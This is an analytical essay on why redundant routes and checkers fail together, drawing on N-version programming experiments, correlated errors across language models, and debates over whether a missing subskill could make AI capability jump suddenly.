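De la Torre and Douglas's model assumes that a general ability makes a student more likely to have mastered each skill, so the skills are not independent. Both methods also require basic subtraction of fractions. If 60% of students can use each method, 84% of the class can use at least one when knowing one method is independent of knowing the other, but only 60% can when the same students know both.

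### Why separate versions fail together

Software engineers have studied this problem since they began using redundancy to guard against programming errors. In N-version programming, several teams each write a program from the same specification without communicating, and the system runs all the versions and adopts the majority output. The hope is that the teams will make unrelated mistakes.

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed why separate work does not make failures independent. Let θ(x) be the chance that a randomly chosen team's program fails on input x. The teams work separately, so for that input two programs both fail with probability θ(x)². Averaging over all inputs gives

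P(both fail) = mean of θ² = (mean of θ)² + variance of θ.

If failures were independent, the probability that both versions fail would be only the squared mean. The variance measures how much inputs differ in difficulty, and it is zero only if all inputs are equally hard. Otherwise, two versions fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent, even if the teams have nothing in common.

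Eckhardt and Lee illustrate the point with two coins. Under one condition, each coin lands tails 40% of the time, and under another, 60%. If the two conditions are equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time overall. But both land tails in 26% of cases, rather than the 25% expected if the results were independent, even though neither coin influences the other.

The gap is much larger when a few inputs are very hard. Suppose every version fails on the same 5% of inputs and each fails independently on 5.3% of the rest, so the average failure rate is 10%. Two versions then both fail on 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053² = 5.3% of inputs, compared with 1% if all their failures were independent. Adding a third version lowers the joint failure rate only to 5.0%, and adding more cannot bring it below 5%. With two such versions at each step, the ten-step task above would succeed 58% of the time, compared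 with 90% under independence. Shared difficulty therefore makes backups less reliable, even though it makes a chain of necessary steps more reliable.

The result applies to the average over all pairs the teams could have produced. A particular pair may do better, and two programs whose faults affect different inputs never fail together.

With majority voting, the penalty for correlated failures can grow with the number of versions. In an invented example with an average failure rate of 2 in 10,000, Eckhardt and Lee calculated that five versions would reduce failures about a hundredfold. If the versions failed independently, the reduction would be more than a hundred-thousandfold. Reaching a failure rate below one in a billion would take seventeen versions, while five would be enough under independence.

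### The Knight–Leveson experiment

In 1986, Knight and Leveson tested independence directly in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each version had to pass 200 random tests before the researchers accepted it. They then ran all 27 on a million further cases and compared each version's 241 output values with those of a trusted program.

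Six of the 27 versions never failed, and 23, including those six, were right more than 99.9% of the time. But at least two versions failed together on 1,255 of the million cases, about ten times the roughly 126 expected from their separate failure rates if failures were independent. Eight versions failed together on two of the cases.

About half of the faults involved two or more programs. For example, the programs had to determine whether three points lie on a straight line, which can be done by calculating the angle at one of them. Some programmers forgot that the angle could be 180 degrees as well as 0. One version failed 231 times because of this and another failed 37 times, and the first failed every time the second did. The shared faults affected programs from both universities, so a common teacher cannot explain them.

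Knight and Leveson limited this finding to one application and did not conclude that redundancy was useless. In figures they published later, a majority vote among three versions failed about 40 times per million cases on average, compared with about 700 for a single version, so voting cut failures by a factor of roughly 18. If the versions had failed independently at the same rates, the vote would have failed only about once per million cases.

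Algirdas Avizienis, a founder of the N-version approach, and several of his former students objected that the programmers were students, the acceptance tests were too weak, and the development process was too casual to count as N-version programming. They pointed to their own experiment, in which only one pair among 82 faults was identical.

In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, the two researchers wrote that their programs were more reliable than those in the critics' earlier studies for which failure rates were available. They also argued that counting identical faults is a weak test of independence, since different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. The critics had not tested whether failures coincided. The critics' 64-page specification also prescribed many of the algorithms, which left the teams less room to differ.

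The reply is persuasive on the statistical point, and a follow-up led by NASA also supports it. For *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, teams at four universities wrote 20 programs under a process close to the critics' own, and according to Knight and Leveson the researchers again rejected independence. We can't tell from either experiment how large the excess would be in programs of a million lines, because the 27 versions were at most about a thousand lines long.

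In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli argue that no experiment can justify assuming independence where failures must be extremely rare. According to Littlewood and colleagues, testers must see a system handle about 46,000 demands without a failure just to be 99% confident that it fails on at most one demand in 10,000.

### Deliberately different methods

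Eckhardt and Lee assumed that all teams draw on the same pool of methods, so the same inputs are hard for all of them. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, let the teams use different methods. Method A then has its own difficulty θA(x) and method B has θB(x), and the chance that both fail is

mean of θA·θB = (mean of θA)·(mean of θB) + covariance of θA and θB.

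Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative. This happens when inputs that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other, and the two methods then fail together less often than independence predicts.

In the earlier example, every version of method A fails on the same hard 5% of inputs and on 5.3% of the rest. Two versions of A both fail on 5.3% of all inputs. If method B has its own hard 5%, which does not overlap with A's, each method still fails 10% of the time, but A and B both fail on only 0.8% of inputs. That is less than the 1% expected if their failures were independent.

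Mixing methods helps on average even when their hard inputs overlap. Since (θA − θB)² is never negative, the mean of θA·θB cannot exceed the average of the joint failure rates for two versions of A and two versions of B. *Testing diverse programs* uses the same kind of model for individual faults and accordingly treats identical probabilities for both teams as the worst case. But if method B fails far more often than method A, a second version of A may be a better backup for A than a version of B.

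Industry has not agreed on whether different software is worth its cost. Littlewood and colleagues report that Airbus used it in the A320, A330 and A340. Boeing decided against it for the 777 because keeping the teams apart would have limited communication between software and system engineers, which helps catch mistakes in the requirements. (Each company did use more than one type of processor.) Boeing's objection applies to agents too, because the difference between two routes' methods will not help if both routes start from the same misunderstood instruction.

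### Coding agents repeat the experiment

Language models make it easy to write many versions of a program. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the 1986 specification to five agent systems running 23 models in total, and asked for a version in each of three programming languages. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests and were then tested on a million cases.

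More than half of these versions, 27, never failed. But at least two versions failed together on 429 cases, 3.7 times the 115 expected if failures were independent. Comparing this ratio with the human programmers' factor of ten is misleading, because a single version failed 10,469 times and chance overlaps with it account for most of the expected 115. Within each language, joint failures were between 17 and 155 times as frequent as expected.

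One mistake caused most of the overlap. Part of the task is to decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, which requires finding the smallest circle that encloses them. Many versions instead calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which can be much larger. Versions by different agents and in different languages contained this mistake and failed on exactly the same cases. The error was in the geometry, so changing the programming language did not remove it.

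Voting still helped, reducing the average number of failures per million from 387 for a single version to 131 for a majority of three. A vote eliminates the rare mistakes of one bad version, but if two of the three versions use the wrong circle, the vote returns their shared wrong answer. The worst of the 17,296 possible trios failed 419 times.

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, compared the gains from majority voting with the gains expected if programs failed independently. Twelve models wrote solutions to 224 programming problems in five languages with three styles of prompt. A single program that had passed a basic check was fully correct 88% of the time, compared with 90% for a majority vote of three programs and 91% for a majority vote of five. These gains were only 43% and 44% of what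 independent failures would have allowed.

When all the programs came from the same model, the share fell to 27% for three programs and 24% for five. With a single language or a single prompt style, it stayed between 37% and 42%, so changing the model mattered more than changing the language or prompt style. Failures also overlapped more on unusual inputs, such as the largest values allowed, where a backup would be most useful. Most of the models were not recent, and the researchers had removed problems that were very easy or very hard, so the exact percentages may not apply to current agents.

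### Different models, same wrong answer

Models also share errors outside programming. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared pairs of models and found that when both answered a question wrongly, they often chose the same wrong answer. Agreement was higher between models that shared features and between more accurate models. One pair from different companies, with no publicly known connection, agreed on more than 99.8% of the questions that both got wrong.

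In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a multiple-choice question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, which is the score 15 separate routes would achieve with a perfect check. This score overstates the models' ability, because with 15 attempts at a multiple-choice question, one will often be right by luck.

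Forecasting provides weaker evidence, though the result seems even more striking. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 typically found among human forecasters. If an error is the gap between a forecast and what happened, some correlation is unavoidable, because two ideal forecasters who both gave an event a 60% chance would have identical errors whatever happened. The human figures also come from other research that used different questions.

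### Copies of one model

The most common backup for an agent is another copy of the same model. Beaumaster and Schrater tested such copies on Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players give each other hints. Each copy read the record of the first two rounds and had to work out which of two hint conventions each teammate was using.

Three copies were all wrong between 3.5 and 18.6 times as often as independence predicts, depending on the model. Beaumaster and Schrater also express this as the number of independent observers that three copies are worth:

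ln P(all three wrong) / ln P(one wrong).

Three copies of a model count as 3 independent observers if their errors are independent and as 1 if they always fail together. For teammates who had received a hint, so that there was some evidence about them, three copies of GPT-5.4-mini were worth 1.64 independent observers, while three copies of the much more accurate Claude Opus 5.5 were worth only 1.11. As a model improves, its occasional errors disappear and the errors that every copy makes remain.

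At its highest reasoning effort, Opus 5.5 used 13 times as many tokens, but its accuracy on these teammates did not change, and three copies were equivalent to only 1.10 independent observers. Mixing models helped a little. In teams drawn from four Claude models, all members were wrong about 7.5% of these teammates, compared with 9.0% in teams of Opus 5.5 copies, even though the mixed teams were less accurate on average.

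Most of the overlap came from some teammates being harder to read than others, as in Eckhardt and Lee's model. People show the same pattern. Three people were all wrong 39 times as often as independence predicts in a data set of image labels, and 2.7 times as often in a forecasting tournament. Forecasters with the same training shared no more errors than those with different training, but members of the same team, who could see each other's forecasts, were wrong together about 15% more often than members of different teams. The forecasters may not have joined teams at random, so this only suggests that two agents that read the same faulty notes may be poorer backups for each other than two that gather their own information.

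### Checks with the author's blind spots

A verifier is also a kind of backup, because an error spoils the task only if the author makes it and the verifier misses it. But both can fail for the same reason. Knight and Leveson suspected that the mistakes programmers share are ones that test writers are also likely to make. They cite a study by Shimeall and Leveson in which extensive testing of eight program versions was unlikely to find the faults that made them fail together.

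The Hanabi results show how much shared errors can weaken a model's checks on its own work. When one copy of Opus 5.5 misread a teammate who had received a hint, the other three copies all made the same mistake 78% of the time. If a second copy checks an answer by working it out afresh and accepts it when the two agree, its false acceptance rate is at least 78%, so the check multiplies the odds of success by at most 1.3. A checker with the same accuracy but independent errors would multiply them by about 8. At the usual pace of progress, the check by a second copy is worth about six weeks, and the independent check about 11 months.

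A different model can also miss errors when used as the checker. In the Colombian law questions, two models that both failed usually chose the same wrong option, so comparing their answers would rarely have revealed the error. Testing the program by running it, or inspecting the database directly, is a better check because it does not depend on another model's reading of the question. But if the model that wrote the program also writes the test, it can build its misunderstanding into the expected result.

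### What shared failures do to the curve

Suppose that two routes each succeed with probability R and that their failures have a correlation of ρ. Both fail with probability (1−R)² + ρR(1−R), so the task's success rate is

P = R + (1−ρ)·R(1−R).

The second term is the gain from a second route. A correlation of 0.5 therefore removes half the gain that independent routes would provide, which is close to what Nogueira and colleagues found for votes among programs.

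With two routes of 20 subskills each and ρ = 0.5, the task reaches 50% success when each subskill's success rate p is 0.953. Task success rises from 10% to 90% as p increases by 0.12, or by 2.73 in log-odds. If each subskill takes two years to go from 10% to 90%, the task makes the same rise in about 15 months, compared with 12 for independent routes and 17 for a single route.

However, the correlation may change. Copies of a more accurate model were equivalent to fewer independent observers, and more accurate models agreed more often on wrong answers. If ρ rose from 0.2 to 0.8 while the task's success rate went from 10% to 90%, the width in log-odds would be 3.17, almost the same as for a single route. The second route would make the whole rise happen a little over a month earlier, but no more steeply.

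Substantially different routes may do better than this. The experiments with AI compare copies or models doing the same job, such as writing the same program or answering the same question. An agent can restore an old version of a program without understanding the new bug, so a misunderstanding that ruins every attempted patch won't necessarily prevent the agent from restoring the old version. Researchers could measure the difference by having agents attempt the same tasks by two prescribed routes and counting how often both fail.

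## A missing subskill and the size of the jump when it arrives

The tasks so far have mostly had subskills that improve together. If one subskill is missing while the others are already good, adding it can suddenly raise task success by a large amount. One of the oldest arguments that AI capability will jump is based on this possibility.

### The last gear

The usual image for this argument comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of advanced AI. In *Hard Takeoff* (2008), he suggested that general intelligence may resemble "a machine that becomes far more powerful once the last gear is added". His evidence was the gap in ability between humans and chimpanzees, which share most of their DNA. He called this only a light suggestion, because the two lineages had enough time to develop many differences. He also noted that evolution cannot literally have left out a gear, since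 every ancestor's brain had to work without it.

A more recent version is *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. They compare intelligence to a nuclear chain reaction, which dies out if each neutron produces, on average, slightly less than one new neutron and runs away if it produces slightly more. They argue that human brains are much like chimpanzee brains but three or four times as large, and that although they grew gradually, a huge gap in ability opened up at some point.

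They do not know what made the difference. One of their suggestions, that many factors may each have to be "good enough" before the whole system works, is close to the product model. For example, AI might lack long-term memory or the ability to keep learning, and become far more capable once developers fix that. They think any of a dozen factors could be the missing one. Their main argument that superintelligent AI would be fatal does not depend on such a leap, but they think the possibility of one makes acting early more urgent.

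The last piece need not be a major discovery. *Missing gear for intelligence*, a page on Issa Rice's wiki, distinguishes the missing-gear argument, in which a small final piece has a large effect, from the idea that intelligence has a "secret sauce" that only a conceptual breakthrough will reveal. *Foom & Doom 1* is closer to the second idea, since it predicts the sudden emergence of a new and far more efficient kind of AI. In the product model, the jump depends only on how often each subskill works before and after the discovery, not on how difficult the discovery was.

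### Improving together or lagging behind

Subskills can be correlated in two ways that have opposite effects on the composite curve. Within one system, they may succeed and fail on the same attempts, which raises task success above the product of their success rates and makes the curve more gradual in p. Across successive systems, they may improve together, so a model that is better at one subskill is usually better at the others, which makes the curve steeper. This does not make the subskills more likely to succeed together on any one system's attempts.

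For example, suppose two subskills each work half the time in one model and 90% of the time in its successor. Their success rates are perfectly correlated across the two models. But if the subskills succeed independently within each model, the first model completes 25% of two-step tasks and the second completes 81%, which are the products of the subskill rates. Similarly, if n independent subskills all have success rate p(t) at time t, the composite success rate is p(t)^n and the baseline widths are unchanged.

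Fixed differences between subskills change little as long as none lags far behind. Let subskill i have log-odds x − di, where x is the system's general level and di is how far the subskill lags. When errors are rare, the earlier approximation becomes

P ≈ exp(−e^(−x)·(e^(d1) + … + e^(dn))).

The differences affect only the sum in brackets, so they shift the curve without changing its shape. If half of the 20 subskills are six months ahead of the general level and half are six months behind, the task reaches 50% success about three months later than if all were equal. The curve's width in log-odds is 3.17, compared with 3.14 with equal subskills.

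A single subskill that lags by years does change the shape. In the next table, each of the 20 subskills again takes two years to go from 10% to 90%, but one trails the others by a fixed time.

| Lag of one subskill | Time from the others reaching 50% to the task reaching 50% | Time for the task to go from 10% to 90% | 10–90 width in the lagging subskill's p | 10–90 width in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
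| None | 18 months | 17 months | 0.10 | 3.14 |
| 1 year | 20 months | 17 months | 0.42 | 3.20 |
| 2 years | 26 months | 20 months | 0.70 | 3.68 |
| 3 years | 36 months | 23 months | 0.78 | 4.21 |

As the lag grows, the other 19 subskills become almost perfect before the last one starts to work. The task then succeeds whenever the last subskill does, and the widths approach those of a single skill, 0.80 and 4.39. A missing subskill that improves at the usual pace makes task success rise later and more gradually than if all the subskills had improved together. Task success jumps only if the missing subskill itself improves quickly.

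### How large the jump is

Suppose a task needs 20 subskills, of which 19 each work 98% of the time and the last works 5% of the time. All 19 succeed in 0.98^19 = 68% of attempts, so the task succeeds in 0.68 × 0.05 = 3% of attempts. If the last subskill improves to 95%, task success rises to 65%.

At the usual pace, a subskill would take about 32 months to go from 5% to 95%. The other subskills would also have improved by then, and task success would reach about 95%. The figures of 3% and 65% therefore apply to a subskill that arrives within weeks, as it might if a new release added a working memory system.

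The size of the jump depends mostly on the other subskills, and it can be large only if they are already very reliable. If each works 90% of the time instead of 98%, all 19 succeed together in only 14% of attempts. The same improvement in the last subskill then raises task success from 0.7% to 13%.

When two subskills are missing, adding the first may barely change the task's success rate. If 18 subskills work 98% of the time and two work 5% of the time, the task succeeds 0.2% of the time. Raising one of the two to 95% brings task success to 3%, and then raising the other to 95% brings it to 63%. Whichever subskill comes second seems to cause the jump, though both matter equally. It is also hard to tell from a near-zero success rate alone whether one subskill is missing or several.

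A workaround makes the jump smaller. Suppose the agent has a second way of doing the whole task, which succeeds 40% of the time, independently of the main route. Success is then 1 − 0.97 × 0.6 = 42% before the agent gains the missing subskill and 1 − 0.35 × 0.6 = 79% afterwards. The jump shrinks from 61 percentage points to 37, because the new subskill helps only in the 60% of cases where the workaround fails.

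If the workaround replaces only the missing subskill, not the whole route, success rises from 29% to 66%, which is also a jump of 37 points. In both cases, a workaround that succeeds with probability w multiplies the jump by 1 − w.

### Why developers may not leave a gap open

AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (2018) reviews arguments for a leap and finds none convincing, though it treats the question as open. AI Impacts, a research group, measured a leap by how many years of earlier progress it equals. Across all technologies, it had verified only about five leaps of more than ten years and knew of several other likely cases.

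They doubt that human evolution is a useful precedent. Evolution did not select chimpanzees for science or engineering, so comparing them with humans at those tasks may be a poor guide to what happens when developers aim for such abilities directly. Humans may also owe much of their success to language and the sharing of inventions rather than to superior individual brains.

They reply to arguments about thresholds with an economic argument. If guns became a hundred times more useful once their bullets exceeded 500 metres per second, manufacturers would spend heavily to reach that speed, until the cost offset much of the benefit. Bullet speed might therefore jump without a jump in value for money.

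The product model supports part of this reply. In the example with 19 subskills at 98% and one at 5%, a one-point improvement in the weak subskill raises task success by 0.68 points, while the same improvement in any other subskill raises it by less than 0.04 points. Developers who want the task to succeed therefore gain about twenty times as much from each point of improvement in the weak subskill, and will probably work on it early if they can.

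But developers can direct money at a missing subskill only if they know what it is. Issa Rice asks whether AI Impacts assumed that people can locate a threshold in advance. The gap is obvious when an agent cannot remember last week's work. If the missing piece is a way of thinking that nobody has identified, the economic reply is much weaker.

### People and tools in the gap

AI Impacts also discusses a version of the argument it calls "uneven skills". To replace a person completely, a machine must be good enough at every part of the job, and by then it may be far better than people at some parts. The first complete replacement would therefore bring a sudden improvement in those parts. The group answers that people rarely have to hand over a whole job at once. For instance, drivers already let computers choose their route, so driverless cars will not suddenly improve navigation.

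In the 20-subskill example, a person who performs the last step with 95% reliability brings task success to 65% before the AI can do that step at all. When the AI also reaches 95% on that step, task success stays at 65%. Tools can also make up for a missing subskill. VentureBeat's *Frontier models are failing one in three production attempts* (2026) reports that, according to Stanford's annual AI Index, models could win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad but could not reliably tell the time. An agent that needs the time can get it from the computer it runs on.

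When a person has to supply the missing subskill, that person does limit speed, an exception that AI Impacts itself raises. If computers can think fast but cannot drive safely, their speed doesn't help a human driver.

Suppose each of the 20 steps takes a person an hour and an AI one minute. Automating the first step shortens the task from 20 hours to 19 hours and 1 minute, which makes it about 5% faster. Automating the last remaining step shortens it from 79 minutes to 20, which makes it about four times as fast. If the AI needs only a second per step, automating the last one makes the task about 180 times as fast.

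People and tools can therefore prevent a jump in the success rate when the missing subskill arrives, but speed can still jump a lot. They can fill the gap only where the tools are available and people are able and willing to help. This limit matters for the scenario that most worries Yudkowsky and Soares, in which an AI acts against people's wishes.

### How far AI abilities rise together

If AI abilities always rose together, no subskill could stay missing for long while the rest became excellent. Researchers have studied whether abilities rise together with a method from intelligence testing. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists summarise this pattern with a general factor, a single score that accounts for as much of the variation between people as possible. Researchers can do the same calculation with AI models in place of people and benchmarks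 in place of tests.

| Study | Data | Variation that one factor explains |
|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac, 2024 | 591 models, 12 benchmarks | 66% |
| Epoch AI, 2025 | benchmarks created since 2023 | about half |
| Krakauer, 2026 | 19 models, 5 benchmarks | 90% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, 2026 | 156 models, 10 benchmarks | 75% |

Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, also checked whether the factor merely reflects the passage of time, since newer models are better at nearly everything. After he removed the time trend, one factor still explained 77% of the variation. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) suggests a more mundane reason for such results, which is that many popular benchmarks measure much the same thing.

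The number of factors a study finds depends heavily on its choice of models and tests. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) contrasts Ilić and Gignac's single general factor with the three found earlier by Burnell and colleagues (comprehension, language modelling and reasoning). The *ADELE technical blog* attributes such conflicts to tests and models that are not varied enough to reveal the structure of AI abilities.

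Abilities in different fields also rise together. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations*, the median correlation between models' rankings on two benchmarks was 0.73. It was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 for those in different categories. Epoch AI warns that comparing models released years apart raises these figures, because such models rank in the same order on almost any test.

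These correlations are between models, so they can't be used as ρ in the beta model, which describes attempts by one system. With 20 subskills at 90% each, setting ρ to 0.73 would give a task success rate of 80%, compared with 12% under independence, and nothing in the benchmark data supports such an increase.

Finding a general factor also does not rule out a missing subskill. The calculation depends on how scores vary across models, so it misses any ability that no benchmark tests or on which every model scores zero.

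### Two explanations for a general factor

In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, Greg Burnham describes two worlds that would produce similar benchmark scores. In the "deep" world, improving one underlying ability improves performance on all tasks. In the "contingent" world, tasks depend on unrelated abilities, but customers want all of them and developers work on each separately.

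In the deep world, general progress would eventually supply a missing subskill, but in the contingent world the subskill could stay missing for years while nobody works on it, then improve quickly once a developer does.

Burnham found slight evidence for the contingent world in a second, much weaker factor. Models that scored high on it were good at acting as agents but worse at vision and advanced mathematics, and the top five were all versions of Anthropic's Claude. Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents, and the benefits apparently had not fully carried over to mathematics. As a better test, he proposes checking whether scores on a truly unusual benchmark follow the general factor, though it is hard to know what is unusual for a model whose training data are secret.

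Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) tracked this difference over time by calculating a separate capability index for each field. Claude models stayed ahead in software engineering, relative to their general level, but the mathematics scores of Opus 4.6 and 4.7 were within one point of their general level. At the recent pace of 14 points a year, one point is less than four weeks of progress, so a lag that small would hardly affect a composite curve.

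### Where abilities lag by years

Comparing models with people reveals larger gaps. Most people find abstract visual puzzles easy and graduate-level science questions very hard, while many models show the opposite pattern. *A Four Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, therefore replaces Ho and colleagues' single scale with four. The four-scale version predicted held-out scores much better than a single scale did.

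At the end of August 2026, the best models were better than every human group, including committees of experts, at scientific knowledge and reasoning. On long practical tasks, they were roughly as good as a skilled generalist, and the trend would take them past a committee of experts by mid-2027. On abstract puzzles, they were probably better than the average person, but would not pass the top human performers until mid-2028.

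The science result reflects breadth of recall more than research ability, as the Policy Lab acknowledges. The dates are also uncertain, because the researchers had scores for only 6% of the combinations of test-taker and benchmark, and four of their ten runs placed the human groups differently.

If these lags are roughly right, the slowest of these scales will limit progress on a task that needs expert performance on all of them. The forecasts assume that each ability keeps rising steadily, so they imply that success on the task will come late and gradually.

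The Policy Lab also tried a version in which a benchmark needs all its skills at once, so success is a product of the skills. That version failed to converge, meaning repeated calculations did not settle on an answer. The version that worked lets a strong skill make up for a weak one. The failure is only weak evidence against the product model, because a lack of data may have caused it. A benchmark score is also an average over many questions, which may need different skills.

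### Chains that slow down and circuits that speed up

The comparisons so far use time or a general index as the driver of progress. *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) uses model size instead, and proves two results about what can make a success curve accelerate.

They started from the scaling law for language models, in which the error in predicting the next token falls as a power of the number of parameters N. Multiplying the probabilities of all the tokens in a correct answer then gives

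P(N) = exp(−c·N^(−α)),

where c measures the difficulty of the task and α the speed of improvement. If the logarithm of −ln P is plotted against the logarithm of N, this law is a straight line with slope −α. It is also the curve that the product model approaches with many subskills, with α·ln N in place of x and c in place of n.

The first result concerns a chain of steps that each follow the law. Multiplying their success rates adds up the exponents:

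−ln P = c1·N^(−α1) + c2·N^(−α2) + …

If all steps improve at the same speed α, the chain follows the same law with a larger c, so its curve shifts to the right without getting steeper. If the speeds differ, the step that improves most slowly soon causes most of the remaining failures, and progress slows. A chain therefore cannot improve faster than the law predicts unless one of its steps does.

This is stricter than the earlier result that multiplication sharpens the curve by a factor of 1.4 in log-odds. The results differ because a single step that follows Hu and colleagues' law already has the shape of a long product, so further multiplication cannot sharpen it.

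The second result concerns a model with several internal circuits, each able to solve the task in its own way. If each circuit follows the law and the model's success rate is that of its best circuit, progress can accelerate, because a circuit that starts worse but improves faster eventually becomes the best one. In this invented example, −ln P starts at 5 for circuit A and falls by 20% with each tenfold increase in size. For circuit B, it starts at 50 and falls by 80%.

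| Model size | Circuit A | Circuit B | Best circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7% | 0% | 0.7% |
| 10 | 1.8% | 0.005% | 1.8% |
| 100 | 4.1% | 14% | 14% |
| 1,000 | 7.7% | 67% | 67% |

A forecaster who had tested only the two smaller models would have extrapolated circuit A's success rate and predicted 8% for the largest. Circuit B improves steadily throughout rather than appearing suddenly as a missing subskill would, but its success rate is too low to notice until it overtakes A.

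To test their law, Hu and colleagues trained models of 0.03 to 2.4 billion parameters, which are tiny by current standards. They let each model try a question until it succeeded, up to 100,000 times, so they could measure success rates that a normal test would record as zero. They used the smaller models to predict that the largest would solve 5.99% of a set of programming problems, and it solved 5.99%. Their predictions for two other tasks exceeded the true rates by about 2% and 19% in relative terms.

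Hu and colleagues looked for acceleration in eight tasks with deliberately unnatural patterns. Five showed it, and the other three lacked some measurements because the smallest models never succeeded. A curve with two circuits fitted better than the simple law, but it has four adjustable parameters instead of two. They call their check of the explanation superficial, and they did not look for the circuits inside the models.

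Later studies of repeated sampling confirmed that, given enough attempts, models can often solve problems they nearly always fail on a single attempt. Model size has become a poor guide to performance. Epoch AI now plots expected benchmark scores against its index of general capability, and on some benchmarks a small gain on the index raises the expected score a great deal.

### Predictable steps and an unpredictable answer

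The questions in *Multi-Step Reasoning in Korean and the Emergent Mirage* come with a worked solution for every step, so researchers can see at which step a sudden rise in scores appears. Fifty of the questions ask for dates in the traditional calendar and take five steps. Another 50 ask for a person's zodiac sign and take up to seven. The researchers fitted a straight line to the weaker models' scores at each step and used it to predict the scores of the five best models. The predictions were accurate at every step except the last.

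The researchers attribute the sudden rise to accumulating errors and expect progress to look linear if the tasks are divided into smaller steps. But accumulating errors should make the predictions worse gradually as steps are added, not turn a predictable score into an unpredictable one after a single extra step. If each step works 80% of the time, a model gets six steps right in 26% of attempts and seven in 21%.

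A simpler explanation is that the weaker models almost never reached the right final answer, so their scores showed no trend to extrapolate. Each model answered each question once. With 50 questions, a model that succeeds 1% of the time has a 61% chance of scoring zero, the same score as a model that cannot do the task at all. Sampling each question thousands of times, as Hu and colleagues did, would show whether the success rate had been rising steadily while still too low for the test to detect.
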